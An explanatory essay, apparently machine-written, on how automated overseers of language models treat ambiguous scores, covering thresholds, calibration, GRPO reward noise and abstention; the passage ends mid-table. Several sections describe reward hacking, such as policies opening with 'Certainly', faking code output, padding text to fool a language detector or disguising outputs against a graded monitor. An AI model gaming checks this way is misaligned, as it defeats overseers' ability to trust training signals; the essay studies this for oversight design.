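# How automated oversight can handle ambiguous cases: abstention, deferral, down-weighting, partial updates and hedged penalties

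## Scores, thresholds and the uncertain middle

Large language models produce far more text than people can read, so developers leave most of the checking to other software. An automated overseer takes a model's output and returns a score, often between 0 and 1, for how likely the output is to be bad, which might mean dangerous, false, or a trick that earns credit for a task without doing it. Most pipelines then fail outputs that score above a threshold and pass those that score below it. This works well for a score of 0.02 or 0.97. A score of 0.45 is harder to act on, but a threshold of 0.5 treats it the same as 0.02. Developers have other options for such cases, though when those options work better than a firm yes or no is an open question.

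### From output to verdict

Overseers come in several types. A classifier learns from examples labelled, for instance, "safe" or "unsafe". An activation probe is a very small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal numerical states instead of its text. It adds almost no computation, because the model produces those states anyway. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and scores each answer for quality, so high scores mark good outputs rather than bad ones. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that receives instructions and the output to be judged, and often writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that judges handle unfamiliar material better than reward models, but judges take many times longer to run.

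Google DeepMind has published an unusually complete account of one working pipeline. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that look for cyberattack requests among the prompts that users send to Gemini, Google's language model. These probes score what goes into the model, not what comes out, but the steps are the same in both cases. The researchers collected prompts with yes-or-no labels, attack or harmless, and trained a probe to turn the model's internal states for a prompt *x* into a score *s(x)* between 0 and 1. They then chose a threshold τ. The verdict is simply:

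flag *x* if *s(x)* > τ

If the probe flags a prompt, a safety measure can replace the normal reply. Nothing after the flag depends on how far the score exceeded the threshold.

Blocking is the most familiar use of a verdict. Anthropic runs classifiers on every user request to its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models. For a related model, some higher-risk requests go to a less capable model and others get no answer, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

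A verdict can also label data. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had an existing model compare pairs of answers to create training data for a reward model, which they later used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The judging model scored each pair four times, and the researchers kept only pairs whose average score difference exceeded 1. This is an early and rather blunt way of treating unclear cases, since it excludes close calls from the dataset.

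Finally, a verdict can change a reward during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used probes and judges to flag outputs while training a small language model. In some runs, they subtracted a penalty from a flagged output's reward. In others, they removed the output from the update, a method they call screening.

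A mistaken label or reward changes the weights of the model in training and so affects outputs that the overseer has not yet evaluated, whereas a mistaken block harms only one conversation.

### Two error rates

An overseer can go wrong in two directions, so one accuracy figure is not enough. The true positive rate is the share of bad outputs that the overseer flags. The false positive rate is the share of good outputs that it flags. (Many papers report the false negative rate, or miss rate, which is one minus the true positive rate.)

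To illustrate the trade-off, suppose an overseer scores 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad, and a developer sorts them into three bands.

| Band | Scores | Outputs | Bad | Good | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | below 0.2 | 850 | 15 | 835 | 1.8% |
| Middle | 0.2 to 0.8 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| High | above 0.8 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |

With the threshold at 0.8, the overseer flags only the high band. It catches 45 of the 100 bad outputs and wrongly flags 5 of the 900 good ones, for a true positive rate of 45% and a false positive rate of about 0.6%. With the threshold at 0.2, it also flags the middle band. This raises the true positive rate to 85%, but the overseer now wrongly flags 65 good outputs, a false positive rate of 7.2%.

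Which threshold is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimizing a weighted average of error rates, in which a false positive on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss. They reasoned that attacks are very rare and that ordinary users should almost never trigger the system. With the same ten-to-one weighting, the 0.8 threshold is better in the invented example, with a weighted sum of 0.61 against 0.87 for the 0.2 threshold. With the same overseer but equal weights, the 0.2 threshold is clearly better, at 0.22 against 0.56.

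When misuse is rare, even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude Fable 5 assess its own conversations for misuse. At a 1% false positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Suppose that the stronger classifier is always right and that one conversation in a thousand is harmful. Then 100,000 conversations would yield 78 correct flags and 999 false ones. Assuming that the stronger classifier is always right is generous, because developers often have nothing better to measure an overseer against than another overseer.

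A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without its false positive rate. For this reason, *IdeaLens* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-generated ideas in long documents, scored 80,000 documents by human writers and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceeded. It also warned that the 1% rate might not hold for other kinds of writing, and measured the rate again in each evaluation. Many safety classifiers simply use a threshold of 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of such classifiers in Southeast Asian languages, found this a poor choice for two widely used ones, ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard-3. Their F1 score, which combines the share of bad items caught with the share of flags that are correct, peaked at a threshold of around 0.1.

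An overseer's error rates depend on the kinds of cases it judges. At a single threshold, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study wrongly flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. At the same threshold, it missed 8.6% of short, plain attack requests and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories.

### What a score of 0.4 means

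An overseer is calibrated if its scores match how often outputs are bad. For example, about 40% of the outputs it scores 0.4 should be bad, and about 90% of those it scores 0.9. In the invented example, 40% of the outputs in the middle band are bad, so a calibrated overseer's scores in that band would average 0.4.

Calibration is different from the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones. If a developer halves every score from a calibrated overseer, the ranking of outputs stays the same, and if the developer halves the threshold too, so does every verdict. But a score of 0.4 now belongs to outputs that are bad 80% of the time. This matters if the pipeline uses the size of the score, for example to set the size of a penalty, but not if it only checks which side of the threshold the score falls on.

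In real systems too, strong classification doesn't guarantee reliable confidence estimates. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared several guard models, which are classifiers that screen prompts and replies for harm. Two of the strongest at classification, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, had less reliable confidence estimates. Language-model judges have a similar weakness. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes them as systematically overconfident, with stated confidence above their actual accuracy. Their scores can also be coarse. Wong and colleagues used a judge that returned whole numbers on a ten-point scale, which left them few possible thresholds and therefore only loose control over its false positive rate.

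Overconfidence limits the gain from handling the middle band well. *Safety Reconstructed* measured this problem separately, as the share of cases that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. The invented example has similar errors, with 15 bad outputs in the low band and 5 good ones in the high band, and no treatment of the middle band will correct them. Still, most of the errors come from the middle band. It holds a tenth of the outputs, but flagging all of them produces 60 errors and passing all of them produces 40, compared with 20 errors in the other nine-tenths.

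Real middle bands can be of a similar size. In one of their designs, Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds, accepted the probe's classification at either extreme, and sent the cases in between, about 8%, to a language model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an Anthropic system for blocking attempts to get around a model's safety training, a first-stage probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The system as a whole refused only 0.05% of traffic, so most of what the probe flagged was evidently allowed through.

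Developers choose the edges of the band and the order of the rules, and that order can keep unclear cases from reaching review. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a light safety filter for Bangla, can refuse a prompt, send it to review or allow it. It first refuses any prompt with an unsafe score of at least 0.43. It then measures uncertainty for the remaining prompts, defined as one minus the probability of the most likely category, and sends those with an uncertainty of at least 0.45 to review. A prompt with an unsafe score of 0.44 is therefore refused, however uncertain the classifier is about it.

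### Two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty can come from the case itself or from the overseer's lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a translation question. Nobody can say how a fair coin will land, and studying more coins will not help. This uncertainty is aleatoric. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but this uncertainty is epistemic, because it comes from a lack of knowledge that a dictionary can supply.

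An overseer's uncertainty is aleatoric when informed people disagree about the output, such as a joke that some readers find cruel and others find harmless. It is epistemic when the answer is clear enough but the overseer lacks the data or ability to find it, perhaps because the output is in a language that barely appeared in its training data.

The same score can come from either kind of uncertainty. The 100 outputs in the invented middle band could all be borderline cases on which a panel of careful reviewers would split 40 to 60, or they could be 40 plainly bad outputs and 60 plainly good ones that this overseer cannot tell apart. A better judge would sort out the second set but would be nearly as stuck on the first. Xu and colleagues therefore use an estimate of epistemic uncertainty to choose which comparisons to send from a reward model to a stronger judge, since they expect a second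 opinion to do little for the aleatoric kind.

A strict pass-or-fail pipeline doesn't need to distinguish between sources of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that the source may be irrelevant if a decision has to be made regardless. The source matters once the system can refuse or delay a decision, or gather more information first.

The boundary is blurry. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict its landing better than chance, so even this textbook case depends on what the analysis takes as given. Likewise, a reply that looks ambiguous on its own may become clear once the overseer reads the rest of the conversation.

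The distinction also has a practical problem. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, review the definitions in use and find that some directly contradict each other. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. On that evidence, the two estimates were measuring nearly the same thing. I would still keep the distinction because it is useful for thinking about remedies.

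 It does count against any pipeline that depends on an overseer to report the two as separate, trustworthy numbers.

### How a verdict reaches the model in training

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, by trial and error. The policy produces an output, called a rollout, for a prompt. A reward function gives the rollout a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward rollouts more likely and low-reward ones less likely. If an overseer supplies some or all of the reward, its errors also affect what the policy learns.

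A reward of 0.7 means little by itself, since it could be excellent for a hard prompt and dismal for an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, solves this by comparing rollouts with each other. Ge (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, calls it the de facto standard. For each prompt the policy produces a group of rollouts, 16 in the work of both Guo and colleagues and Wong and colleagues. Each rollout then receives an advantage:

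advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the effect. In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout gets the same advantage, so one questionable sentence can count against an entire answer.

A single wrong flag can change the advantage of every rollout in a group. Suppose two rollouts in a group of four solve the task and earn a reward of 1, and the other two fail and earn 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the overseer wrongly flags one of the correct rollouts and the penalty brings its reward down to 0, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The flagged rollout's advantage drops from +1 to −0.58, the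 other correct rollout's advantage rises from +1 to +1.73, and the advantages of the two failures rise from −1 to −0.58.

When nearly all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel a developer's attempt to reduce a penalty because the evidence is weak. If all 16 rollouts earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from the group. If the overseer penalizes just one of them, that rollout gets an advantage of about −3.9 and the other fifteen get about +0.26 each. These advantages are the same whether the penalty is 0.1 or 1, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the penalty.

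Researchers disagree about whether to keep the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026) criticizes it for inflating advantages on prompts where nearly all rollouts in the group get the same result, at the expense of prompts where results are evenly split. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) removes it, along with a correction for length, in a variant called Dr. GRPO. With that variant, the lone penalized rollout would get an advantage of −0.94 for a penalty of 1 and −0.094 for a penalty of 0.1, so the advantage stays proportional to the penalty. Ge, however, proves that the division speeds up learning under mild conditions. In Ge's experiments it helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion the difference was too small to detect. Wong and colleagues kept the division.

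Neither version of the formula accounts for doubt about the reward itself. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, noted that current methods rely fully on the reward signal even though no one can guarantee its reliability on complex tasks. Its example was PRM800K, a collection of step-by-step judgments on mathematical solutions. About 20% of the labels were wrong, even though trained annotators had assigned them carefully.

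### Alternatives to pass or fail

An overseer can treat the 100 outputs in the invented middle band more softly in five broad ways. Under abstention, it gives no verdict on them. Deferral sends them to a stronger or more expensive judge, which may be another model or a person. Down-weighting keeps them in training but gives each less influence than a clear case. A partial update limits what an unclear case can affect, for example to some rollouts, tokens or policy parameters. A hedged penalty grows with the strength of the evidence, so an output that scores 0.4 loses less reward than one that scores 0.9.

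Abstention here means that an overseer gives no verdict on a policy's output. A policy can also abstain, by declining to answer a question or replying that it doesn't know, and a large literature studies how to train language models to do this at the right moments. Either kind of abstention can happen without the other. If a user asks for the birth date of an obscure poet, the policy might reply that it doesn't know, and the overseer might confidently score that reply as good. Or the policy might state a date without hesitation, and the overseer might be unable to tell whether it is right.

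## How forced yes-or-no verdicts distort training

A pipeline with a single threshold has to pass or fail ambiguous cases whose scores fall in the middle. During training, that choice helps determine which outputs the policy learns to repeat. The threshold that makes the fewest mistakes can also give the policy the weakest signal.

### What the threshold discards

With a threshold of 0.5, sixteen rollouts with scores between 0.02 and 0.45 all pass, so GRPO has no differences to learn from. *What Broke & Why* favours graded rewards for this reason. When every attempt at a hard problem fails, a graded reward can still separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Coarse scales have a milder form of the same problem. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored work in whole numbers from 1 to 10, which produced ties 10.9% of the time. The researchers then passed GPT-5.5's reasoning to a second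 model and read a continuous score from that model's token probabilities. This removed the ties and improved results by 2.1 points.

A threshold can also hide gradual change. Suppose training pulls every score halfway towards a threshold of 0.5, so that 0.1 becomes 0.3 and 0.9 becomes 0.7. Many more outputs are now borderline, but no verdict has changed. In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) constructed 14 similar shifts for a judge that grades mathematics and science answers on seven criteria. None of them showed up in pass-or-fail grades, but all 14 did when the judge had a third grade for criteria that an answer partly meets. Cole built these shifts deliberately, though, and four searches for a naturally occurring exploit that was completely invisible in pass-or-fail grades found none.

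### Why the training signal depends on J

Suppose an output earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if the overseer flags it. A good output then earns 1 − FPR on average, where FPR is the false positive rate, and a bad one earns 1 − TPR, where TPR is the true positive rate. The difference between the two averages is the signal gap:

J = TPR − FPR

Now let *p* be the share of bad outputs in a large group. The group's mean reward is:

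mean = (1 − *p*)(1 − FPR) + *p*(1 − TPR) = 1 − FPR − *pJ*

Subtracting this mean from each average reward gives the average advantage before any division:

good outputs: +*pJ*

bad outputs: −(1 − *p*)*J*

The term 1 − FPR cancels because the group baseline removes whatever all outputs receive alike, so only J separates good outputs from bad ones. If J is 0.5, the policy gets half the push that a perfect overseer would give it, and if J is zero, it gets none, however many outputs the overseer flags.

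Gupta and Joshi (2026) give an equivalent derivation in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of overseer errors in reinforcement learning. They note that the result is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the mean. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which makes the gap J/σ. Both versions assume that an overseer's chance of error depends only on whether the output is good or bad.

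### Two thresholds for the same scores

In the invented example, 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad. A developer with one threshold can flag either the high band alone or both the high and middle bands.

| Bands flagged | Bad outputs missed | Good outputs flagged | Total errors | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High only | 55 | 5 | 60 (6.0%) | 0.45 − 0.006 = 0.44 |
| Middle and high | 15 | 65 | 80 (8.0%) | 0.85 − 0.072 = 0.78 |

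The second threshold makes a third more errors, but its signal gap is 75% larger. An error count weights all mistakes equally, whereas J divides missed bad outputs by the total number of bad outputs and wrongly flagged good outputs by the total number of good ones. Catching one more bad output therefore raises J by 1/100, while wrongly flagging one more good output lowers it by only 1/900. Flagging a band reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the band is bad, but it raises J whenever the band has a larger share of bad outputs than the whole batch. The middle band is 40% bad and the batch is 10% bad, so flagging the band adds errors but raises J.

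J is not always the right guide either. When GRPO divides by σ, the gaps become 2.04 for the high band alone and 2.18 for both bands, so the lower threshold loses nearly all of its advantage. This happens because flags are rarer at the high threshold, which makes σ smaller and each flag more influential. If half the outputs were bad and the overseer's error rates stayed the same, the gaps would be 1.06 and 1.56. The better threshold depends on the training algorithm and how often the policy misbehaves, as well as on the overseer.

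Gupta and Joshi also report an open disagreement over whether developers should maximize J or precision (here, the share of accepted outputs that are good). In this example, the lower threshold does better on both measures. Its precision is 98.2%, compared with 94.2% at the higher threshold.

### How much random error training can tolerate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether a noisy overseer merely slows learning or changes where it ends up. They modelled each prompt as a multi-armed bandit, a standard abstraction in which a learner chooses repeatedly among several options, or arms. Each arm is a recurring way of answering the prompt, and training moves probability from one arm to another. In the simplest version, with one good arm and one bad arm, the probability *p* of a bad answer changes at this rate:

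d*p*/d*t* = −η (J/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Here η is the learning rate. Everything multiplying J is positive as long as the policy gives both good and bad answers, so only the sign of J determines the direction of change. Bad answers disappear over training when J is above zero, stay equally common on average when it is zero, and replace good answers when it is below zero. Rad and colleagues call this switch a phase transition. In their model, noise affects only the speed of learning while J stays above zero, and an overseer with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

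This changes if training includes a KL penalty, a common term that keeps the policy close to its starting point. The policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. That balance depends on J, so a noisier overseer leaves the policy permanently worse.

To test the model, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python programming tasks, with eight rollouts per task and no KL penalty. They got verdicts from unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, and then flipped verdicts at random. The table gives the share of 594 held-out tasks that the policy solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs of 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved about 12.8%.

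| J | Bad programs passed | Good programs failed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

(Papers in this area usually treat acceptance as the positive verdict, so their "false positive" is a bad output that passes. J is the same under either convention.)

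The results support the predicted switch at zero, but the runs were too short to show whether the noisy policies would eventually catch up.

In the two rows with a J of 0.3, passing bad programs did more damage than failing good ones. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for late training, but under those formulas bad answers disappear faster if the overseer never fails a good output, which favours the opposite order. The division by σ may explain the difference better. Early on, when the policy fails about 87% of tasks, J/σ in a large group would be about 1.6 for the overseer that fails good programs and 0.7 for the one that passes bad ones. Groups of eight narrow this gap but don't reverse it.

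Other experiments have found both more and less tolerance for noise than the model predicts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, giving a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30%, for a J of 0.4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same test from entirely random rewards, for which J is zero. Its gains largely vanished on a newer test. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but some suspect that the model had already seen the older problems. Since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model, the apparent tolerance for noise may be partly specific to Qwen models.

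### Errors that a policy can exploit

Real overseers make systematic errors, unlike the random verdict flips that are convenient for experiments. Gupta and Joshi collected measured error rates, which show that some overseers err more by accepting wrong answers and others by rejecting correct ones. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. A language model checker on the same problems accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.50. On a different set, a reward model accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

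The rule-based checker's errors came mostly from details such as notation and formatting. These errors are systematic, meaning they depend on features of the output that a policy can learn to produce or avoid. A random error, by contrast, depends only on whether the output is good or bad, so the policy can do nothing to cause or avoid it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic checker errors. They trained two small models on arithmetic problems, starting with an accurate checker and adding one type of error to it at a time. Random errors mostly delayed learning. So did rejecting correct answers in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid the format. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. One model switched to Chinese, and the other fooled the language detector by adding repetitive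 English words.

Accepting wrong answers was more dangerous. When the checker accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word. Its arithmetic stayed mostly sound, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the policy wrote fake code, made up the code's output and gave that as its answer. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the accurate checker.

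J cannot explain the collapse. This checker accepted every correct answer, so J could fall to zero but not below it, and the random-error model predicts collapse only below zero. J compares good outputs with bad ones, but the policy was learning from the difference between outputs with the magic word and outputs without it. Egashira and colleagues therefore measured how outputs with a given feature perform under the true reward, which they call the feature's conditional advantage. Rewarding a common feature led to collapse when its conditional advantage was negative, but accuracy usually levelled off when it was positive.

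A lower initial error rate did not guarantee a better result either. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were slightly above or below the right one. When the researchers changed the checker to stop accepting errors on one side, it accepted fewer wrong answers but training went worse, probably because the remaining one-sided allowance taught the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

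These results matter for the middle band because its outputs may well share a feature that confuses the overseer, such as an unusual style or language. If the overseer passes the whole band, a policy can learn to use that feature to get bad outputs passed. The policy may instead abandon the feature, even where it is harmless, if the overseer flags the whole band. Simulating a monitor by flipping verdicts at random cannot show either effect. Systematic errors don't always become loopholes, though. Gupta and Joshi cite weak unit tests that raised the training reward without changing accuracy on held-out tasks.

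Developers cannot tell from the overseer's verdicts alone which of these is happening. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider an overseer that accepts all correct outputs and perhaps some wrong ones. Training uses only the verdicts, so it would proceed identically whether or not some accepted outputs were wrong, and no analysis of the training record can distinguish the two cases. Developers need outside information, such as an audit that establishes whether a sample of accepted outputs is correct.

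### When raters have to choose one answer

Calculating J requires knowing which outputs are really bad, but even an audit may not give a single answer for contested outputs. Developers usually combine several people's ratings of an output into one label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies rating indeterminacy, where more than one rating of an output is reasonable.

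Ten people might be asked to rate two jokes as "harmful" or "harmless". For the first joke, four are sure it is harmful and six are sure it is harmless. For the second, all ten think either answer is defensible, but they have to choose one, and four choose "harmful". Both jokes get a 4–6 split. If the raters could have selected every answer they considered reasonable, "harmful" would have received four selections for the first joke and ten for the second. A majority label discards even the split and records both jokes as harmless, so an overseer trained on such labels can't learn from them that raters disagreed about the first joke or found the second ambiguous.

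Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity and factual consistency. They asked the models both for a single choice and for every reasonable option. The human data contained only single choices, so the researchers repeated their analysis under a range of assumptions about how often a person who chose one option would also have accepted the other. They then selected judges by various measures of agreement with people and checked how well those judges filtered content and estimated how common a property was. Judges selected by single-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those selected using the full sets of reasonable answers.

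In a toxicity example from an earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, the best judge depends on how many raters who marked comments "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best of five judges and matched people's filtering decisions 61% of the time. If 30% would have, Sonnet matched 55% of the time and Mistral Small 84%, but Sonnet still ranked first on the standard agreement rate. Nobody had measured the true percentage. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option where possible, or collecting both kinds of rating for a small sample.

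Forced labels can distort J in the same way. Suppose 20 of the 60 good outputs in the invented middle band are borderline cases that raters could equally have labelled bad. Relabelling them as bad lowers J from 0.44 to 0.37 for the higher threshold and raises it from 0.78 to 0.82 for the lower one, even though the overseer and the outputs are unchanged.

### The case for binary verdicts

Binary verdicts still have the advantage of being easy to audit. A reviewer can label a sample of outputs and calculate the true positive rate, the false positive rate and J directly. Graded scores need more upkeep because developers have to check that a 0.4 means what it should and continues to do so. Cole's three-grade solution requires the boundaries between grades to stay fixed, but they drifted by more than sampling noise could explain in both the mathematics and science experiments.

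A pass-or-fail verdict can also remove differences that don't matter. If sixteen harmless rollouts score between 0.01 and 0.03, they all pass and the policy doesn't change. With a graded reward, GRPO would divide by the standard deviation and turn those tiny differences into full-sized advantages.

Some requirements are all or nothing, and partial credit can undermine them. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a reward that adds a judge's score to the result of a strict check on generated code. Code that lacks a required function gets nothing from the check, but a judge's score of 0.4, weighted at 0.5, still earns it 0.2. On a hard task where the group averages less than that, training makes the broken code more likely. The paper suggests setting the judge's score to zero whenever the check fails, or using the judge only to rank outputs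 that pass. Either way, the hard verdict applies where the requirement is clear, and the graded score covers the rest. *What Broke & Why* similarly qualifies its own advice, warning against rewarding intermediate steps unless the overseer can judge them reliably.

Finally, a binary verdict gives a policy less information about the overseer than a graded score does. With graded scores, the policy can detect when a small change makes an output look slightly less suspicious and improve its disguise step by step, whereas a yes-or-no verdict changes only when the output crosses the threshold. This is a reasonable argument for withholding scores, but the protection is limited because a policy receives a very large number of verdicts during training. In an experiment by Li and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten training runs against a binary judge collapsed, mostly because the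 policy learned that the judge accepted empty answers. Graded scores did no better in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), where a policy trained without any regularization learned to raise its scores from a judge with a five-point scale by adding superfluous brackets and HTML tags.

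## Abstention: giving no verdict on unclear cases

An overseer that can abstain gives a yes-or-no verdict only when its score supports one. In the invented example, it passes the 850 outputs in the low band, flags the 50 in the high band and gives no verdict on the 100 in between. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a paper on how language-model judges handle conflicting evidence, traces the idea to Chow, who in 1957 worked out when a character-recognition system should refuse to answer.

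### When abstaining is worth its cost

Chow's rule treats abstention as a third option with its own cost. Let *p* be the probability that an output is bad, and let c_FP, c_FN and c_A be the costs of a false positive, a miss and an abstention. The expected cost of each option is:

flag: (1 − *p*) × c_FP

pass: *p* × c_FN

abstain: c_A

Flagging is cheaper than abstaining when (1 − *p*) × c_FP is less than c_A, and passing is cheaper when *p* × c_FN is less than c_A. Rearranging gives the two thresholds:

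flag if *p* > 1 − c_A / c_FP

pass if *p* < c_A / c_FN

If either kind of error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of 0.2, the overseer should flag outputs it scores above 0.8, pass those below 0.2 and abstain in between. These thresholds are the edges of the middle band in the invented example. Abstaining on the band's 100 outputs adds a loss of 20, and the 20 errors in the other bands add another 20, for a total of 40. The total would be 60 if the overseer passed the whole band and 80 if it flagged the whole band.

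The abstention band narrows as the penalty for abstaining rises. If either kind of error carries a penalty of 1, the band disappears when the abstention penalty reaches 0.5, because guessing on a fifty-fifty case also carries an average penalty of 0.5. Unequal error penalties move the two edges of the band separately. If the penalty is 10 for a false positive, 1 for a false negative and 0.2 for abstaining, the overseer should flag only at probabilities above 0.98 but still pass cases below 0.2.

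The rule needs calibrated probabilities. An overconfident overseer reports 0.95 when the true probability is 0.7, so it gives verdicts on cases where it should abstain. The rule also needs a value for the harm done by abstaining, which is often harder to estimate than the harm done by an error. Depending on the pipeline, an abstention might take up a reviewer's time, frustrate a user or lose a training example.

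### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases an abstaining overseer decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. A stricter threshold usually lowers both. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve, which later researchers, including El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010 and Geifman and El-Yaniv in 2019, developed from Chow's idea. With a good uncertainty score, risk falls quickly as coverage shrinks, because the first cases the overseer abstains on are mostly ones it would have got wrong.

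The invented example has three bands, so its curve has only a few points. The table adds J, calculated on the decided cases alone.

| Cases decided | Coverage | Selective risk | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low band only | 85% | 1.8% | 0 |
| Low and high bands | 90% | 2.2% | 0.74 |
| All, passing the middle | 100% | 6.0% | 0.44 |
| All, flagging the middle | 100% | 8.0% | 0.78 |

Abstaining on the middle band leaves 20 errors in 900 decisions, or 2.2%, which is far better than either forced verdict. But the signal is no stronger than when the overseer flags the whole band. The overseer catches 45 of the 60 bad outputs it still decides and wrongly flags 5 of the 840 good ones, so J is 0.75 − 0.006 = 0.74. The top row has the lowest selective risk, but the overseer passes everything it decides, so a policy would learn nothing from it. Selective risk alone is therefore a poor guide for choosing an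 overseer to train with.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases

A developer who wants at most 10% of an overseer's decisions to be wrong can't ensure this by accepting only judgments with a confidence of at least 90%. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested this method using Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to judge which of two answers people preferred. On MT-Bench, a set of such comparisons, the model was at least 90% confident in 91% of cases, and it was wrong on a quarter of those.

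Their own method, SCOPE, instead sets the threshold using cases with known answers. It begins with a better measure of uncertainty. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first (or second), so SCOPE queries the judge twice, with the answers in both orders, and averages the two probabilities that answer A is better. If the judge gives A a 90% chance when A comes first but only 30% when it comes second, the average, *p̄*, is 0.6. The uncertainty score is the entropy of this average:

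*s* = −[*p̄* ln *p̄* + (1 − *p̄*) ln(1 − *p̄*)]

Entropy peaks at about 0.69 when *p̄* is 0.5 and falls towards zero as *p̄* approaches 0 or 1. Here it is 0.67, so a judgment that looked confident in one order now counts as very uncertain. An entropy limit of 0.50 allows a verdict only when *p̄* is below 0.2 or above 0.8. This gives a band like Chow's, but its edges come from labelled data instead of costs.

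To set the limit, the developer runs the judge on the labelled cases and counts, for each candidate limit, how many judgments it would accept and how many of those are wrong. With a target error rate α, a limit qualifies if:

(errors + 1) / accepted ≤ α

The added 1 allows for an error on the next, unseen case. With a target of 10% and 500 accepted judgments, at most 49 can be wrong. SCOPE uses the most permissive limit that qualifies. If no limit qualifies, the judge abstains on every case.

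The researchers tested this on 2,000 comparisons from each benchmark. They used half to set the limit and half to measure the result, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. The table shows some of the results for a 10% target.

| Judge | Benchmark | Error without abstention | Coverage | Error on decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MT-Bench | 26.9% | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MT-Bench | 24.5% | 54.3% | 9.8% |
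| Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench | 24.3% | 59.4% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | RewardBench | 13.4% | 93.5% | 9.9% |

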